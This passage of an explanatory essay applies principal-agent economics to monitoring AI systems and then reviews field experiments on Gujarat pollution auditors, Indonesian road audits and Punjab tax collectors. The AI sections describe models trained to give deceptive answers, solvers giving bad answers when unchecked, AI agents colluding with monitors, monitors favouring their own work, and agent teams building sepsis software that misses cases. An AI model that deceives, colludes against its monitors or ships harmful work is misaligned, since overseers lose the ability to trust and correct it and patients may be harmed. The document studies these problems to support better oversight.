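Ann may do better still without Bob. In another of their examples, Bergemann and colleagues show that a principal who knows only how likely each bias is should often set a single limit for everyone, at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If *p* is 0.1, Ann would bar every driver from going beyond about 905 metres, and her average loss would be 0.0066. This single limit gives her a smaller loss than any of the three arrangements with Bob until *p* reaches about 0.15. Below that point, Bob's information would help her less than his influence would hurt her.

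*Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the best rule for an agent who tends to go too far is to guarantee him a basic set of choices and choose at random how much more freedom he gets. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that a principal may prefer an agent who disagrees with her. If Ann is almost sure that the crowd will be at the pier, a scout who shares her view may not look anywhere else, while a less certain scout will think more places are worth checking. Ann has to weigh this extra information against the scout's different judgement about where to park.

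### A menu that punishes lies

Ann can improve on all of these arrangements by choosing which rewards Bob may select. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the driver might have. By picking a schedule, Bob in effect reports the driver's bias, and his report may be false. If he reports *b̂*, the driver receives:

| Where the driver parks | Reward |
|---|---|
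| On the seafront, between 0 and 1 | −2*b̂a* |
| At a distant place *ā*, beyond the eastern end | (*ā* − 1)² − 2*āb̂* |
| At 1 − *ā*, equally far beyond the western end | (*ā* − 1)² − 2(1 − *ā*)*b̂* |
| Anywhere else | Forbidden |

The charge of 2*b̂* per kilometre in the first row corrects the driver by making him behave as if his bias were *b* − *b̂*, so he parks at the crowd if Bob tells the truth. If the menu contained only this charge and let the driver park anywhere, Bob would understate the bias by 100 metres, and the van would always park where Bob wanted it.

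The two distant places prevent this. The rewards there are just high enough to attract the driver when his remaining bias would otherwise take him past the end of the seafront. After an honest report he has no remaining bias, so he never goes to either place. But if Bob understates the bias by 100 metres, the driver leaves for the distant eastern place whenever the crowd is in the last 100 metres of the seafront.

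Suppose *ā* is 1.8, which puts the distant places 800 metres beyond each end. If Bob is honest, the van is always 100 metres from where he wants it, and he loses 0.01. If he understates the bias by 100 metres, he gets exactly what he wants on nine days in ten. On the tenth, the van is more than 800 metres from the crowd, which raises his average loss to about 0.056.

Bob doesn't gain from small lies either. If he understates the bias by only 10 metres, the van parks a little closer to where he wants it on 99 days in 100, which lowers his average loss by about 0.002, but the remaining day raises it by about 0.005.

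Ann doesn't need to know Bob's bias, or even its direction. She only needs an upper limit on its size, *w̄*, and must choose

*ā* > 1 + *w̄* + √(*w̄*² + 2*w̄*).

If Bob's bias is at most 0.1, the distant place must be at least 560 metres beyond the end. If his bias could be as large as 0.5, the distance must be about 1.6 kilometres. Bob will then report honestly, and the van will park at the crowd every day.

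### What the menu requires

Ann has to know the form of everyone's preferences. In the model, each person's loss is the square of a distance, and each bias is the same wherever the crowd gathers. If the driver wanted to go further east only on sunny days, a fixed charge per kilometre wouldn't correct his bias.

She must also be able to steer the driver precisely with rewards that cost her nothing. This is unrealistic for a van driver, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising an AI system's reward need not cost money.

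Bob must know the driver's bias exactly. If he honestly underestimates it by 50 metres, the driver leaves the seafront one day in twenty, and Ann's average loss is about 0.036. If Bob could set any rewards he liked and made the same mistake, she would lose only 0.0225. The penalties that deter a dishonest monitor therefore increase the loss from an honest monitor's mistakes.

The extreme actions must be available to the agent, and bad enough to deter the monitor without being disastrous for the principal. This is hard to guarantee with AI. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses a well-known contract for a principal who doesn't know everything her agent can do. The case for that contract assumes that the agent can't severely harm her, and the institute doesn't want to assume this about AI.

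Finally, Bob and the driver must not collude. Both would gain if Bob understated the bias and the driver promised to stay on the seafront anyway. UK AISI lists deals between AI agents and a monitoring system as an open problem, and notes that AI systems may be able to make credible promises more easily than people, for example by sharing their code. It also asks what "independent" should mean when one AI model monitors another. The institute is funding research by Bergemann, Morris and others on these questions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

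Even the upper limit on the monitor's bias may be hard to establish, because an AI monitor's bias can depend on how people use it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own work than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one test, the chance that a model rated working code above faulty code fell from 99% to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. The bias was much weaker when the models rated other systems' work, so developers who test a monitor only on such work may overestimate its reliability.

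### What does a trained model want?

Bergemann and colleagues suggest several ways to understand an AI system's "preferences". Taken literally, they are whatever training has reinforced. During training, developers' software scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. More cautiously, "preferences" can be a summary of a model's consistent choices, with no claim about what happens inside the model. They cite evidence that larger models make more consistent choices, though the wording of a prompt can also affect these choices. They also treat preferences as a standard of coherence that powerful AI systems may come to meet.

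*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "incentivized" to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. A reward in this sense is not like Bob's wage, which he can look forward to and spend.

The difference matters for the menu. The driver can read a reward schedule and work out that he should leave the seafront. A model that learns only by trial and error would respond this way only if it had tried the extreme actions during training, under the schedules for the wrong bias. If it hadn't, the threat that keeps the monitor honest might not exist.

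### An auditor who has to make an effort

Bob learns the driver's bias without effort, so the menu doesn't address the problem of a monitor who would rather not look. Agarwal and colleagues model this problem with a *solver*, which produces answers, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to check them.

Suppose the solver gains 2 points by giving a bad answer, but its reward falls by 5 points if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns 10 points for catching a bad answer. Every check costs it 1 point, and it loses another 2 if the answer turns out to be good. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 2/5 of answers, or 40%, and the share of good answers is

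(10 − 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%.

If the solver's penalty doubles to 10 points, the auditor checks only 20% of answers, and a quarter of all answers are still bad. As with the thieving waiter, a larger reward for the monitor would reduce misconduct.

Trained models may never settle at this equilibrium because each keeps adjusting to the other, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. Their program tries eight sets of rewards and more often uses those that have recently worked well.

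Agarwal and colleagues tested this on two language models. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. By the end of training, the solver gave wrong answers 29% of the time on problems not used in training, down from 62%. With fixed rewards, the figure stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the new solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems because it declined to answer more often. Each version was run only once, and these figures don't measure how carefully the auditor checked.

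In the experiment, the researchers could also settle disputes reliably by running the code, but most work has no such test. *alignment as equilibrium design*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, suggests sending disputed answers to a slower and more accurate procedure, such as a debate between AI systems, and occasionally checking whether the auditor missed something. The post also assumes that the solver and auditor don't collude.

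Changing the rewards during training partly answers an objection to Bergemann and colleagues' approach. In *what transactive energy already knows* (Knowledge Problem), the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that a mechanism built on a designer's fixed beliefs needs both feedback to correct it and somebody with the authority to revise the rules. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static.

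### Scoring models against one another

Without reliable tests, a principal can compare reports from several agents, as Ann did with her oyster testers. Bergemann and colleagues show that if rewards are free and unlimited, the principal can use this method to obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that different kinds of agents hold different beliefs about the others and the principal knows those beliefs. Each agent reports what kind of agent it is, and the principal scores how well the beliefs of that kind of agent predict the others' reports. The scores must be large enough to outweigh any gain from lying. In the paper's two-agent example, honesty raises an agent's expected score by 2/9 of a point, so multiplying the score by 45 offsets a gain from lying worth 10 points.

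In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) developed a version for language models that doesn't require the principal to know these beliefs. A small model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer to a question, then predicts it again after seeing a second model's answer. The second model earns a higher score the more its answer improves the prediction, so nobody has to know the correct answer to score it.

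Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers, using an expert about one-sixtieth its size. This restored most of its lost accuracy and worked better than asking a much larger model to judge the answers directly. In other tests, models judging answers directly did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the scoring method still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

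The method has limits that matter for monitoring. Scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics and physics, but hardly at all in the humanities. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues don't claim to have solved collusion.

### When nobody checks the whole

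Monitoring can also fail when the agents have no conflicting aims. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but they couldn't do both.

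With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the other two. When the agents built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest safety gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another.

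On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it could harm patients and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem *diffusion of responsibility* because each agent kept to its own part of the job and none took charge of the whole.

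Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A similar arrangement worked for teams writing consulting proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and all the agents worked towards a shared goal. A safety lead who can change anything has a lot of discretion, so the remedy would be riskier if the lead had a bias like Bob's.

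## Do better incentives make real monitors more honest?

Economists have tested some of these ideas on working auditors, village officials and tax collectors. In the most informative experiments, researchers chose at random who would work under new rules and then measured the facts themselves. They needed to do this because an auditor who reports more pollution may have become more honest or may have visited a dirtier factory.

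### Auditors chosen by the polluter

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, began requiring plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

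In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

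- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

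Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. This table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| System | Auditors' reports | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Some auditors seem to have lied to protect their clients. But the colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Overstating a clean plant's pollution doesn't help the client, so these auditors were probably not protecting anyone. Duflo and colleagues suggest that they wrote down a figure just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring.

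Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Did the plants clean up?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

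The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

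### Which of the four changes mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. But higher pay alone probably would not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who continued to invent readings could have kept the whole increase, as Bob could with a larger flat wage.

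Even the accuracy bonus looks too small to explain honest auditing by itself. It gave the best auditors 17,500 rupees more than the worst, which is less than the average cost of measuring. Auditors with typical costs must have had some other reason to be honest, such as the fear of losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

The bonus may still have helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the pollution reported under the old one. But all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have caused some of the rise.

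Duflo and colleagues compare the repeat readings to Rahman's secret tests. They argue that Gujarat's regulator didn't need to change anything, because pollution already varies unpredictably. With either check, the monitor can't give the right answer without looking.

Unlike Ann, who knows how much is missing from the till because she took it, the regulator had to rely on the colleges to learn how much a plant polluted. The results are consistent with Rahman's argument that pay should depend on a fact the monitor can't guess, but they don't test his claim that a principal can manage without a second monitor.

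The experiment is closer to a test of Kofman and Lawarree's outside auditor, whom the principal trusts and sends in at random. The colleges were independent in one respect, because the rules never allowed them to audit these plants. But nobody checked the colleges, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

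### Auditors who might be corrupt

Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. A national agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for it to audit every project in 283 of the villages, and told the villagers this before construction began. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that many people considered the agency itself corrupt. More audits might therefore only have given the auditors a share of the stolen money.

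To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village reported spending and what they estimated the road had cost.

In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money for the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's estimates put the reduction between about 7.5 and 9 percentage points, though one was below 5 and could have arisen by chance.

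The auditors' ratings also partly agreed with those of the engineers, who worked separately. Villages that the auditors rated better for administration had less money missing. Olken concludes that the auditors were "not completely corrupt", which does not establish how many took bribes.

This result is good news for anyone who relies on imperfect monitors. It is consistent with Mishra's claim that even a corrupt superior can deter some theft, but it doesn't test that claim, because Olken changed how often the auditors came, not how honest they were or what they earned for finding theft, and he didn't observe any bribes they received.

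Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but the problem was usually a breach of procedure, such as a missing receipt, which couldn't prove theft in court. The main threat to village officials was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting.

Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that the audits reduced the missing share in those villages to about 6%. This supports Hurwicz's idea that voters can be the last guardians, if somebody tells them what happened. But Olken didn't randomize election timing, so those villages may have differed in other ways.

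The audits may also have replaced some theft with favouritism. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, where the chance for an average household was around 30%. Olken found some evidence that these jobs were favours, although relatives might instead have been hired because they were more reliable workers.

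### When villagers do the monitoring

Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages, his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed.

The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work for free and then charging the project for their labour. A worker who exposed this could hope to get his wages back, whereas a villager who exposed the theft of gravel would share the benefit of a better road with about 2,500 other adults. The difference fits the old argument that a monitor needs a personal stake in what she finds. Olken is more cautious about this explanation than about the effect of the audits, because he didn't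 assign the stakes at random.

In other villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable and the forms had no measurable effect on theft. The heads had apparently given them to people who would approve of the project.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examine Olken's experiment and find that the two kinds of monitoring interfered with each other. Encouraging people to take part had a large effect on missing money in villages without a guaranteed audit, but no effect in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect a credible auditor to do it. If so, adding a monitor can make the existing ones less effective, even if nobody takes a bribe.

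All of this happened in a single round of projects. Olken warns that villages might learn how to bribe auditors who come back year after year, and suggests rotating them often. Tirole made a similar argument about moving civil servants from post to post.

### Tax collectors on commission

Neither experiment shows what better pay does to bribes. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015) studied this directly in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The province divides its cities into 482 property tax districts, each with a team of three officials. Over two years, the researchers put 218 of these teams on performance pay. The teams received an average of 30% of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on earlier years, or a comparable bonus.

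Khan and colleagues start from a model of collusion much like Mookherjee and Png's. In it, the collector already knows how much tax an owner owes and can take a bribe to record less. They collude only if the tax saved is more than the commission the collector loses plus what the risk of evasion costs them both.

Suppose two owners each owe 10,000 rupees. One has a house that she secretly rents out, and the other has a shop on a main road, where evasion is riskier. If each bribe is halfway between the least the collector will accept and the most the owner will pay, a 30% commission has opposite effects on them:

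| | House | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the risk to the owner | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of the risk to the collector | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Bribe without a commission | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Least the collector accepts with a 30% commission | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Most the owner will pay | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Result with the commission | Bribe of 6,500 | No bribe; tax of 10,000 |

The researchers found both effects. By the end of the second year, revenue was about 10% higher in districts with performance pay than in the others. Nearly all the increase came from a small number of properties. Each team on performance pay added about 74 more properties to the tax register than a team without it, or around 3% of the taxable properties in an average district. More than half of the newly listed properties dated from before the scheme began in 2011, so the collectors had probably known about many of them already.

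Most other owners paid no more tax, but they reported that the going bribe for a property like theirs rose by 594 rupees, or about 32%, and that people paid bribes more often. Owners whose properties the collectors had newly listed or revalued paid much more tax and didn't report this increase in bribes.

Of the field experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing a theory of collusion. The researchers assigned the commission at random, and under the model it should raise taxes for some people and bribes for others. The evidence on who belonged to which group is weaker, because the collectors decided which properties to revalue. The bribe figures also come from a survey, which asked about similar properties because few people in a pilot would say whether they had paid a bribe themselves.

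The result is more relevant to monitors who take bribes to stay silent than to monitors who fail to look. The collectors already had much of the information, and the commission gave them a reason to reveal it. Inspectors who reported how they spent their time showed little sign of working longer hours.

### Does paying for accuracy work?

Khan and colleagues compared three versions of performance pay. The first rewarded only revenue. The second also gave a bonus to teams that scored well on a survey of assessment accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction, and reduced the pay of those that scored badly. In the third, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams on a wider range of criteria, including a director's opinion.

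Current-year tax revenue rose by about 16% under the first version, 8% under the second, and 4% under the third, though the last increase could have been chance. The second version pleased taxpayers slightly more than the others, but it didn't make assessments more accurate and may have made them less so.

This contrasts with Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate at about the time they began to earn more for accuracy. Several differences between the two schemes could explain the contrast. In Gujarat, the bonus rewarded only accuracy, and the researchers had also stopped plants from choosing their auditors. In Punjab, collectors kept their districts and could keep making deals with the same owners. Their bonus also depended partly on whether taxpayers were satisfied, and owners who had bribed a collector for a low assessment may have been satisfied.

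### A game with a corrupt punisher

Field researchers rarely see people pay bribes. In a laboratory, they can allow bribes in some games and forbid them in others, which shows more clearly how bribery affects cooperation.

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) used a *public goods game*, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally. A player who puts in $10 gets back only $5 of it, so she earns more by keeping her money and sharing in what the others give. But if a leader will fine her $8 for keeping it, she earns more by contributing. If the leader instead accepts a $2 bribe to overlook it, she can keep her money and end up $3 better off than if she had contributed. Each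 of the other three players then gets $5 less.

The experiment had 194 participants, according to LSE. Allowing bribes reduced the public good by 25%. Giving the leader more power reduced contributions further, although in games without bribery stronger leaders usually increase them. One possible reason is that a leader who can punish people harshly can also frighten them into paying him instead of contributing.

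The researchers also tested remedies such as transparency. These helped in some conditions but could reduce contributions even further when leaders were weak and the possible gains from cooperation were small. Players who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more willing to accept bribes. This fits the idea that the same rules can support honest or corrupt behaviour depending on what people have learned to expect, but the players' upbringing was not randomly assigned, so the difference may have other causes.

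A small bribe could sway Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer, Ed, and the game confirms that this weakness matters when people can pay the bribe. The game doesn't test their main argument, that the fear of losing everyone's cooperation will make an enforcer do his duty. To test it, researchers would need to vary how much the enforcer stood to lose and let the public see whether he had punished.

### What would a direct test look like?

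Rahman's contract would be fairly easy to test in a chain of restaurants. The owner could secretly take money from the till on random nights and pay some managers for reporting exactly how much was missing. Other managers would get a flat wage, and a third group would face ordinary recounts. Hidden cameras could record who counted the money. None of the four experiments compares these arrangements. The covert tests of wage inspectors and airport screeners didn't show whether the prospect of a test made anyone more careful.

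Rahman's most distinctive prediction is that in workplaces where real misconduct has almost disappeared, a monitor will keep looking if the principal plants something for him to find, and will otherwise stop. The evidence from Gujarat can't test this, because violations there were common.

Testing Strulovici's result would take a different experiment, in which players could accuse one another, offer bribes and hire further investigators. Researchers could then vary the largest fine and see whether honesty broke down. In Gujarat the colleges checked the auditors and nobody checked the colleges, so the chain of monitors was too short to show such a breakdown.

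Even a long chain might not settle the question, because Strulovici's proof relies on monitors thinking many accusations ahead, which real people may not do. If people stayed honest in an experiment, the proof would still be correct, but it would be a poorer guide to how actual inspectors behave.

According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, when punishment is effective, people should keep cooperating after someone breaks the rules and leave the punishment to the enforcer. An experiment could test this prediction by comparing groups that do this with groups that also stop cooperating for a round. The bribery game didn't include this comparison.

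The regulator in Gujarat compared the auditors' readings with those of trusted colleges, much as Ann checks Bob against her own oyster bed. Ichihashi and colleagues predict that this will be more reliable than having the auditors check one another, as in the peer-checking contracts. The evidence from Gujarat also doesn't show whether they are right. A regulator could test the prediction by paying some auditors for matching the colleges and others for matching a fellow auditor, and sending a separate team to measure the pollution in both groups.
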